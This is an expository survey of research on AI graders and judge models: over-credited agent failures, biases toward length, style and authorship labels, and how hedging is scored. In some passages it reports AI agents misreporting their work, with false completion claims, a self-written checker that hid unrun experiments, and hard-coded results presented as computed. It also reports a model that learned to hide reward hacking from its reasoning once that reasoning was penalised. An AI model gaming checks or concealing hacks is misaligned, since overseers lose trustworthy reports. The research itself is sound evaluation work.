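*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge model accepts such claims. The study used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline, in which software compares the final database with the correct one. The judge model could read the agent's actions, the tools' replies and the final message, but not the database check. The agent had failed in 52 of the 62 test trajectories. With a generic rubric, the judge model passed nine of those failures.

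In one trajectory, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent then told the customer that the flight was booked. In another, the agent described how much the customer would save by downgrading some tickets but never downgraded them. The judge model gave both trajectories at least 0.85 out of 1. Its input included the payment error, but it apparently gave more weight to the agent's confident ending.

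Quinn and colleagues then tried to improve the rubric. They showed a language model some training trajectories that the judge model had got wrong, together with the true outcomes, and had it revise the criteria. The new rubric directed the judge model to evidence such as tool errors and whether the agent had carried out the request. With this rubric, the judge model passed six of the 52 failures, down from nine. It caught the failed booking, the missing downgrades and one other false success, and made no new false passes. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 among 47 failures.

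The study is small, and neither rubric produced a good grader. With either one, the judge model rejected eight of the ten τ-bench trajectories in which the agent had succeeded, and the two rubrics' overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount. A grader that failed every trajectory would have been more accurate than either. Quinn and colleagues used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and judge, so the error rates may not apply to the much stronger models that now do most grading. They argue that false passes matter most because they let a faulty agent into use, while a false failure usually requires only another attempt.

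Adding examples to the prompt did not help. When the researchers gave the judge model four labelled trajectories along with the generic rubric, it wrongly passed 17 of the 52 failures, almost twice as many as without the examples.

### Checking whether the work happened

Some faults in a finished text are almost impossible to find without a record of how the agent made it. For example, an agent may write in a paper that it ran an experiment five times and averaged the results. If it ran the experiment only once, the sentence and the table can look exactly the same.

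Lee and colleagues required the agents to submit their code and logs along with each paper. The instructions stated in advance that the numbers in the paper had to match entries in the logs. An automated grader then compared the paper with the code and the records, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed at least one integrity item. The most common problems, which often occurred together, were:

- the paper did not match the code (90 submissions)
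- reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence (85)
- the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed (68)
- the agent used data during development that it should have held back for testing (23)

The strict pass mark explains little of this. If passing 90 percent of the integrity items had been enough, 104 submissions would still have failed. All the submissions that passed either standard came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 submissions passing every item. It was also the judge model, so it may have somewhat favored its own work. Lee and colleagues had it grade every submission four times and counted an item as passed only if at least three of the four verdicts were passes, but repetition would not remove a consistent preference.

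The researchers also read 64 trajectories themselves to find out what went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent accepted its own checks too readily. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that used the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A grader that gave points for verifying the work could easily have rewarded this. In 34 trajectories, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

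These results are a strong reason to look at process, but they do not support scoring efficiency. In an integrity check, graders use the trajectory to check whether statements in the finished work are true. If the agent claims in the flood briefing that its estimate is based on 40 years of river readings, graders can use the log to check whether it ever opened them. The hydrologist would want to know that and could not tell from the text. The number of tool calls the agent made does not affect whether the claim is true.

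The two aims can conflict. Opening the original records and repeating a calculation take time and tokens, so a rubric that rewards economy gives an agent a reason to skip these checks. Good records also take work to produce. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the agent did not supply adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments or a separate log for each training run.

### When scoring the reasoning changes it

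Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can look like a direct view of the working process, but it can also change when a grader scores it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task.

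Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, found that terms associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed hacks would have thought that the problem was shrinking.

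For comparison, Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a similar run, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

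A rubric for reports could create the same incentive if developers used its scores in training. Suppose it gave points for stating that the author had checked every figure against the original source. An agent could earn those points by adding the statement without checking anything, which takes far less work than checking the figures. Comparing the statement with a log of the files the agent opened would make a false claim easier to catch, as long as the agent could not write the log itself. Even code and logs need careful reading. In two submissions to *Into the Unknown*, the agent had typed results directly into its code and presented them as the output of a calculation.

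## How length, polish and signs of machine authorship affect scores

Decades before language models, computers marked essays by counting surface features such as length and punctuation. Today's judge models process the whole text, but length, polish and signs of machine authorship can still change their scores, as well as those of human experts.

### Marking essays by counting

Ellis Page (1967), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, described a program that predicted teachers' marks without understanding the essays. Page used "trin" for a quality that matters to a human reader, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for something a computer could count in its place, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

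At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by American school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program counted 30 proxes in each one. Page then used multiple regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgments:

predicted mark = constant + (*w₁* × *prox₁*) + (*w₂* × *prox₂*) + … + (*w₃₀* × *prox₃₀*)

Essays tended to get higher marks if they had longer words (a correlation of 0.51), more commas (0.34) or more words overall (0.32). Length had the largest weight in the combined formula, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match.

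For a stricter test, Page worked out the weights from one set of essays and used them to mark 138 others. His table of the correlations between the program and four human judges was headed "Which One is the Computer?" and identified the five only as A to E. All the correlations were between 0.44 and 0.61, and the program did not stand out.

The program even predicted teachers' ratings of creativity about as well as their ratings of ideas. It largely ignored word order, so an essay with its sentences shuffled would have received much the same mark, but this did little harm as long as students put their sentences in a sensible order. Education Week (1995), reporting on a later version of the software, used length to explain how a prox works: human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores, so a computer can use the word count to predict those scores.

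### When a good predictor stops working

A count is a useful proxy for quality only while the two are correlated. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants, and scores its essays with human raters and a program called e-rater. The program measures features such as errors in grammar and punctuation, average word length, and the number and length of the parts of the essay's argument.

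E-rater works well on essays by people. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compared it with human raters on 569 GRE essays. Their agreement was 0.88 on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 0.76. The median e-rater score was the same as the human score at every level of human rating except the highest.

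Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, tried the program on essays by AI. Ten language models wrote 200 essays each on two GRE topics. Professional GRE raters, who did not know that any of the essays came from AI, scored them from 0 to 6, as did e-rater. These are the average scores for five of the models:

| Model | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
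|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | +0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Llama (first version) | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

E-rater gave all ten models a higher average score than the human raters did. The difference is clearest for the first Llama model. Human raters gave 78 percent of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5 percent of them a 4 or higher.

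Hao (2026) explains in *AI-assisted Writing* that students who write accurate sentences in well-organised paragraphs often reason well too, so language features are useful indirect evidence of reasoning. But a language model can write accurate sentences even when its argument is thin. E-rater found slightly fewer grammatical errors in Llama 3 8B's essays than in GPT-4o's, but human raters scored Llama's essays half a point lower. ETS had set e-rater's weights using essays by people, and in the models' essays, good grammar was no longer good evidence of reasoning.

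E-rater still ranked the ten models in almost the same order as the human raters, swapping only the top two. The inflation matters more when AI essays are compared with students' essays. An e-rater score of 5 was a fair estimate of a human rater's score for a student's essay, but about 0.8 points too high for a typical essay by Llama 3 8B. Newer models probably argue better, which would narrow the gap between e-rater's scores and human scores without correcting e-rater's weights.

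### Length

Early studies found that judge models often preferred long answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called this verbosity bias and defined it as favoring longer answers even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate. When the researchers padded answers with repetitive lists, all the judge models they tested were prone to prefer the padded versions, though GPT-4 much less so than the others.

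A year later, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had four judge models compare chatbots' answers overall and on five separate criteria. A chatbot's overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with its score for style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. The researchers then altered the answers of the top-scoring chatbot and had a judge model score them again:

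| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These changes were not equally large, since rewriting a whole answer sarcastically alters far more text than changing one fact. An answer cut to the minimum may also be harder to follow. The correlation with style might exist because judge models picked a winner first and then gave it a matching style score. Even so, a major factual error should probably lower an answer's score more than a loss of detail or charm. The judge models in this study date from 2023 and 2024.

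More recent results on length are mixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judge models on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers and found almost no verbosity bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge model's verdict was below 0.011 for every model. The order of the answers mattered more. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, picked the answer in its favoured position about 69 percent of the time.

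*Judging the Judges* tested five of the same models on answers that the researchers had deliberately padded, and got very different results. In this table, a positive number means a preference for the longer answer and zero means no preference:

| Judge model | Preference on padded pairs | Correlation in the 21-model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
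| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two columns use different scales, but the first three models clearly preferred padding in one test and showed no sign of preferring length in the other. The most likely reason is that the tests used different kinds of text. Padding adds nothing useful, so preferring it is a fault. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may be more thorough or merely rambling, and these differences in quality can hide a preference for length. If the longer answers in a set really are better, an accurate judge model should prefer them, so a correlation of zero isn't always the right target. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt for comparing answers, and they warn that verbosity bias could reappear with other rubrics or tasks.

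*Judging the Judges* also included pairs in which one answer was cut short. All five models preferred the complete version at least 88 percent of the time. For the Llama and Gemini models, this could reflect the same preference for length. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not favour padding, so they were probably responding to the missing content.

The design of the whole grader matters as well as the judge model. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied a system that scores students' short answers about situations at work or school, such as a quarrel between two project leaders. Judge models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series look for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression formula turns the findings into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers took 545 answers, which averaged 54 words, and added text to them:

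| Added text | Average length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 words | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 words | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 61.6 words | 3.09 |
| A summary of the situation | 95.7 words | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66.0 words | 3.28 |

Duplicating an answer lowered its score slightly. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier study, in which the same trick raised the scores given by an older kind of automated system by an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. Summarising the situation made answers 77 percent longer but had almost no effect on their scores. The stock sentence raised scores a little, perhaps because it describes behaviour that the system is meant to reward, whether or not the student would behave that way.

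No human raters marked the altered answers, so the study doesn't establish how large the penalty for duplication should be. It does show that a grader can largely ignore padding when its designers have told it what to look for. Other graders may not do the same. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judge models for a range of biases and found that these biases were still widespread, even in strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

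Human experts can favour longer answers too, as the law professors did. An automated grader that ignored length might therefore agree with experts less often than one that gave it some weight.

### Good ideas in weak prose

Polish can also affect scores for understanding. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, Feser and Tschisgale (2026) studied 116 short explanations by ninth-grade students in Hamburg. The students had to explain why an astronaut in space cannot hear a colleague shouting, but can hear him faintly when their helmets touch. The reason is that sound can travel through the helmets but not through a vacuum.

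An expert in physics education gave each explanation one score for understanding and another for language. The language score covered vocabulary, sentence structure and how well the ideas were connected, but not spelling or punctuation. A second expert independently scored about a third of the explanations, and the two experts' scores agreed closely on both measures.

Eleven automated graders then scored the students' understanding. Nine were machine-learning systems trained on the expert's scores, and the other two were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, prompted with the expert's scoring scheme. All eleven were more likely to underestimate students whose language was weaker. With each one-point drop on the five-level language scale, the odds of underestimation rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the grader. A grader that underestimated 10 percent of students at one language level would underestimate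 about 13 to 30 percent of those one level below.

Not all of these effects were statistically significant, and the study used only one physics question. It also could not fully separate language from content. An expert may work out what a student means from a clumsy sentence, while the grader may treat the same sentence as incomplete. The student's physics score still depends partly on writing ability. The graders mainly penalized weak prose, and strong language did not consistently lead them to overestimate understanding. Feser and Tschisgale note that earlier research found a similar bias in human science teachers.

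Walsh and Ivan found much less sensitivity to language. They changed random characters in their students' answers, and scores hardly fell until about a third of the characters were wrong. At 30 percent, the text was barely readable, but the average score was 2.98, compared with 3.11 for the originals. Scores also generally changed little when another language model rewrote the answers at a higher or lower reading level. The rewrites were supposed to keep the meaning the same, so they tested wording more cleanly than poorly worded explanations by real students, which often differ in more than wording.

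AI-written work is more often fluent but of uncertain substance. However, a grader with the bias in the physics study could still give a misleading result when comparing a fluent AI briefing with a hydrologist's rougher one, because it might miss some of what the hydrologist understood.

### What people mean by "slop"

Many readers have come to distrust polish. They use the word "slop" for generic, low-quality text that seems to come from AI, and some rubrics include a penalty for it. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define the word, then grouped their answers into seven kinds of fault.

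Three professional copy-editors marked these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries, some written by people and some by AI. Before marking each text, the editors said whether it struck them as slop overall. The table shows how much they agreed on whether each fault was present, measured by AC₁, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Theme | Fault | Agreement |
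|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the information | Density: too little content for the length | 0.55 |
| | Relevance: material that does not suit the task | 0.24 |
| Quality of the information | Factuality: false or unsupported claims | 0.75 |
| | Bias: a slanted or unsuitable viewpoint | 0.73 |
| Style | Structure: repetition and formulaic sentences | 0.15 |
| | Coherence: poor organisation | 0.51 |
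| | Tone: wordy, unnatural or needlessly complex language | 0.24 |

The first four faults mainly concern substance and the last three style, but the two groups overlap, since a wordy text scores badly for both density and tone. The editors generally agreed with each other more about substance than style, with relevance as the main exception.

All seven faults made an editor more likely to call a text slop. Relevance was the strongest predictor, followed by density and tone. In news articles, the significant predictors were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias, while in the short search answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. A reader who calls a text slop may therefore be objecting to its facts, its phrasing or both.

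The editors' agreement on the overall label was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.12 and 0.11 for each pair (0 is chance level). They agreed more on where the problems were, with 64 to 80 percent of the passages one editor highlighted overlapping another's.

Automatic measures did not predict the editors' overall "slop" label well. Shaib and colleagues tried statistics for features such as repetition, word length and sentence structure. The best version used only sentence structure and reached an AUROC of 0.68, which means it would rank a text the editors called slop above one they did not about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

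Language models did worse. Given the editors' full guide, GPT-5 labelled 8 percent of the texts slop, while the editors had labelled about 34 percent. It flagged only 12 percent of the texts the editors had labelled slop, and most of the texts it flagged did not have that label from the editors. Its kappa with the editors was 0.01, but the editors' agreement with one another was about as low, so the problem lies as much with the label as with the model.

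When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it found at least one problem in 80 percent of the news articles, close to the editors' 82 percent. The editors had also marked 81 percent of the articles it flagged, but flagging every article would have raised that figure to 82 percent, so the apparent improvement doesn't show that GPT-5 could tell which articles the editors would mark. The passages it highlighted also rarely matched the editors'.

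Newer models may do better, but they would still need a clearer criterion. "Does not read like AI slop" is a poor rubric line because graders can't tell which fault it refers to, and experts may not agree about it either. A line about unsupported claims would probably give more consistent scores. Confusing slop with machine authorship makes this worse, since some rubrics for detecting AI text count careful hedging and completeness as signs of a machine.

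### When the label changes the verdict

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested whether readers judge the same text differently when their belief about its author changes. It used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one small incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions in 30 of those styles, and the researchers asked 556 people and 13 language models whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched each style.

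Some saw no information about the authors, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often each group chose the version by GPT-4:

| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measure the bias by subtracting the second row from the third. For people it was 13.7 percentage points in favour of the text labelled human, and for the models it was 34.3. All 13 models showed a larger bias than the people did. The original labels named Queneau, whose fame might have added to the bias, but the models showed much the same bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". A second experiment, with texts by 14 different models, found a bias of 25.8 points.

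One exercise required a text without the letter "e", a rule that anyone could check. The English translation of Queneau's version obeys the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 29 percent of trials when the labels were correct and 64 percent when they were swapped. Among people, the share choosing it fell from 39 to 18 percent. Each group had only 31 to 38 trials, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the models evidently did not apply the rule consistently.

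Their explanations changed too. For an exercise in Cockney dialect, one model praised the human version's "extensive phonetic representation" when the labels were correct. With the labels swapped, another model called the same text "nearly incomprehensible". In the second experiment, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations that a model had given for the same two texts under opposite labels. The model had switched its choice in 32.5 percent of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the texts followed a formal rule, the argument switched sides in 30.1 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reflect how they chose.

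Labels may matter less for a flood briefing with figures that a reader can check than for literary style, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but the exercise without the letter "e" is a reason not to count on that. In many of the expert comparisons in earlier sections, including those by the law professors, reviewers weren't told who wrote what, which prevents this bias unless they guess.

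Reviewers guess whether AI wrote a text, and their guesses can affect their scores. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. They used an automated grader calibrated against admissions officers' ratings, and found that after ChatGPT appeared, the essays improved markedly in grammar, style and clarity and more modestly in substance. But in the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point drop in an applicant's chance of admission, after adjusting for the rest of the application. The drop was 2.6 points after also adjusting for essay quality.

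To find out why, the researchers asked five admissions officers to rate a mix of essays and say how likely it was that AI had written each one. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected AI had written. The automated grader also gave lower scores to the essays they suspected most, but the gap was smaller, so quality probably explains only part of the difference. Greater suspicion was still associated with lower ratings after the researchers adjusted for measured quality, whether AI had actually written the essay, and the applicant's background.

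The officers could reasonably consider authorship, because the programme forbade applicants to use AI and an admissions essay is partly a test of the applicant's own writing. Authorship would be irrelevant to whether a flood briefing is correct. But the officers were often mistaken. Of the essays they thought were probably written by AI, a commercial detector classified about a third as human-written. So some applicants who wrote their own essays probably lost marks for sounding like a machine.

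## How graders treat hedged and overconfident claims

A hedge can change whether a claim is true. Deleting "may" from a sentence about flood risk, for example, can turn an honest estimate into a false claim. Graders will misjudge such a sentence if they treat hedges only as style, but rewarding every hedge will encourage padding.

### When a hedge is accurate

Suppose the flood briefing discusses restoring a wetland upstream of the town. The only evidence is a computer simulation of the lower valley, in which the wetland lowered the river's peak in most winter storms, usually by a few centimetres. The briefing could report this in three ways:

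| Version | Claim | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Restoring the wetland would probably lower winter flood peaks slightly in the lower valley. | Reflects what the simulation found |
| Too broad | Restoring the wetland would probably lower winter flood peaks slightly throughout the river basin. | Covers places that nobody simulated |
| Too strong | Restoring the wetland will substantially lower winter flood peaks in the lower valley. | Covers the right place, but with too much certainty and too large an effect |

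Chen and colleagues define a claim's scope as the range of situations it covers, and its strength as how firmly it is stated for those situations. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which gives scientific claims a single score for overstatement, found signs that both were overstated. Overstated claims used more words of certainty, such as "guaranteed", and completeness, such as "fully".

"Probably" is an accurate hedge here because the wetland did not help in every simulated storm. If the briefing also said that the simulation does not prove the wetland is the best use of public money, that sentence would be padding if nobody had suggested that it was. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between ordinary caution, which points to a limitation in the evidence, and defensive qualification, which has no support in the material the writer had and only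 makes the claim harder to fault.

The appropriate amount of caution varies between academic fields, as it did between the law professors' questions. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to classify journal articles and found that in most fields, nearly all of them contained hedges. Hedges were less common in a journal about fractals and another about electronics, possibly because mathematical proofs don't need them. A rubric that required the same number of hedges in every field would wrongly penalise mathematicians for stating proven results with certainty.

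### Why counting hedges is not enough

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and evidence. It is easy to check for a forecaster who makes many predictions, because about 70 percent of the events they call 70 percent likely should happen. To judge a single claim, a grader has to compare its wording with the evidence.

Some automated tests look only at the wording. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a calibration test in which a program counts hedges and checks for disclaimers. The test can catch a disputed claim stated with no hedge, but not a hedge in the wrong place. *Jagged Judges* (2026) prompts a judge model to label a response "hedged" if it contains opposing arguments, expressions of uncertainty or caveats. The matched wetland claim and the padded one would get the same label.

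A hedge can also earn points for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a rubric that awards up to four points for phrases such as "I think" and "it depends" because they make the other person less inclined to argue. The rubric excludes empty filler, but it measures openness in conversation.

A rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring calibration. Its five-point scale gives an entirely wrong answer 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is unconfident, and gives "I don't know" 3. This works when the grader has the correct answer. Nobody yet knows how the real wetland will perform, so a grader would have to judge the briefing's confidence against the simulation.

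Counting a language model's hedges is a poor way to judge whether its answers are right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 percent of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 percent. But they distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

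### Measuring whether a grader notices

A good grader of calibration should ignore harmless edits and respond to meaningful ones. Chen and colleagues measure these abilities separately. Let *J*(*x*) be the grader's verdict on a text *x*, and *J*(*Tx*) its verdict after an edit *T*. Then

invariance: *S* = Pr[*J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*)], for edits that leave the construct alone

sensitivity: *R* = Pr[*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*)], for edits that change the construct

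If a grader keeps its verdict after 19 of 20 harmless edits, *S* is 0.95. If it changes its verdict after 6 of 20 edits that overstate a claim, *R* is 0.3.

A grader that passes every claim without reading it never changes its verdict, so its *S* is 1 and its *R* is 0. A grader that changes its verdict after every edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. Averaging *S* and *R* would give both of these useless graders 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers together. Most earlier research on judge models' biases measured only something like *S*, but a grader with a high *S* can still have an *R* as low as 0.

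To measure both, the researchers had a language model make single edits to scientific sentences in four domains. A model from a different family checked the edits, and seven judge models from other families graded the sentences. Three human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. They saw each pair of sentences in random order, alongside the evidence, without knowing which one had been edited. An edit entered the test only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect, and the researchers dropped any type of edit on which agreement was below 0.75. This left 246 edits that changed the construct and 96 that did not.

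The judge models gave grades, which the researchers turned into verdicts by applying a cutoff. A more sensitive cutoff catches more real changes but also flags more harmless ones. To compare the models fairly, the researchers chose a cutoff for each that kept *S* at 0.90 or above. *S* averaged 0.945, which is high partly because of this choice, and *R* averaged 0.319. The main finding is that, at these cutoffs, the judge models missed about two-thirds of the changes that human annotators had recognised as overreach.

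The models were better at noticing wider scope than greater strength. Average sensitivity was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a difference of 0.121. The table shows how often each kind of edit changed the verdict:

| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
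| Presenting a single observation as a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Dropping the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Adding a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Making the register more formal | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Changing the formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |

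The grader noticed removed hedges less often than any other meaningful edit. It can see a quantifier such as "all" in the text, but deleting "may" leaves a fluent, confident sentence. People can miss the deletion too. The annotators' instructions warned that someone looking only for added content would see no difference between a claim with a hedge and the same claim without it.

All seven judge models were more sensitive to scope, but the difference ranged from 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.222 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Resampling the original sentences gave a 95 percent interval of 0.052 to 0.189 for the average difference. Edit length does not seem to explain the difference, since the typical edit changed a sentence's length by about 5 percent in both groups.

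The boundary between the groups is less certain. The judge models detected dropped conditions more often than two of the four scope edits, and dropping a condition arguably both widens and strengthens a claim. Chen and colleagues report that a different grouping, devised after they saw the results, explained 50 percent of the variation between edit types, compared with 40 percent for the original grouping.

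### What the test leaves open

This test treats the human annotators' judgments as the right answers, so it does not measure how often another expert would notice the same edits. The annotators also had the advantage of seeing the original and edited sentences side by side, while the judge models graded sentences on a scale. Landesberg's results on chatbot answers suggest that separate scores can hide differences that a direct comparison reveals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge model might detect a change without altering its verdict.

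This is probably not the whole explanation. The model that checked the edits did see both sentences together, but it marked the edited one as claiming more in only 24.1 percent of scope edits and 8.8 percent of strength edits. In an earlier version of the study, it rejected all 12 strength edits, and each time its output identified the change but dismissed it as unimportant. These figures come from a larger set of edits, not all of which human annotators had checked, so they are only supporting evidence.

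Most of the seven judge models were small and inexpensive, and stronger models may do better. The most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an *R* of 0.561, compared with 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same item the same grade only 41 percent of the time, so noise may explain some of its changes of verdict, though its *S* of 0.917 limits how many.

The researchers also had to drop the two kinds of harmless edit that made sentences longer, because the annotators could not agree on whether the extra words changed the claim. Some of the early padding, such as "as is well known", looked like filler but asserted something that the evidence might not support. *S* therefore covers only edits to formatting, register and clause order, and does not measure resistance to padding.

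The researchers did not run some of the planned analyses. The paper's abstract and conclusion state that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but the body lists this as a prediction that was not measured. If true, it would help explain an earlier finding that asking models for accuracy made their summaries overgeneralise more. The researchers also did not run the planned tests of majority voting and panels of judge models, so it is unknown whether these common remedies for unreliable grading improve *R*. The paper also lacks tests with a finer set of verdicts, in other languages and with looser standards of human agreement, and a comparison with newly annotated labels.

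All the meaningful edits made claims broader or stronger, so the test cannot show how a grader treats a claim that is too weak for its evidence.

### Penalties and rewards for hedging

Early experiments found that some judge models penalised hedges even when they should not have mattered. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), judge models had only to decide whether an answer was correct, given a reference answer. GPT-4o recognised 92.7 percent of one set of correct answers as correct, but only 73.7 percent when phrases such as "I'm not sure" were added. GPT-4 Turbo showed no such drop, and human judges in a smaller test were almost unaffected, with 87.3 percent accuracy without the phrases and 87.0 percent with them.

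Newer judge models do much better on factual questions. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made wrong answers sound certain and correct ones tentative, then asked judge models to pick the correct answer from each of 500 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 99.0 percent of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8 percent and gpt-oss-120b 92.4 percent. A warning about confident phrasing raised the last two scores to about 96 percent. The researchers report no scores for the same answers before the rewording, so tone may not explain all the remaining errors.

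Tone may influence a judge model more when it reviews a new research paper, because there is no known answer to check the paper against. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers, once in a more confident style and once in a more hedged one, with instructions to preserve the content. Six AI reviewers scored each version separately. Each reviewer gave the confident version the higher score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hedged version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0 percent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 percent only in the hedged one.

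The confident versions of these rewrites had fewer hedges and more emphatic words such as "clearly". In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, adding hedges alone to the confident versions lowered their scores. Adding emphatic words to the hedged versions also lowered their scores, so the reviewers were not rewarding every sign of confidence.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat hedging as style, whereas Chen and colleagues treat it as part of the claim. In fact, Chen and colleagues removed extra hedges from their list of harmless edits for this reason. If a paper's original wording suited its evidence, a version with far more hedges would understate its results, and a slightly lower score could be fair. The originals had an average of 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. A well-calibrated reviewer should then prefer the original to either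 rewrite. The average scores, out of 10, were:

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the originals significantly higher than both rewrites. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, which is harder to defend. The comparison is imperfect because the claims in the originals may already have been too strong or too weak, and the rewriting may have had other effects. Human reviewers did not rate the rewrites, so it is unclear whether they would have had the same preferences.

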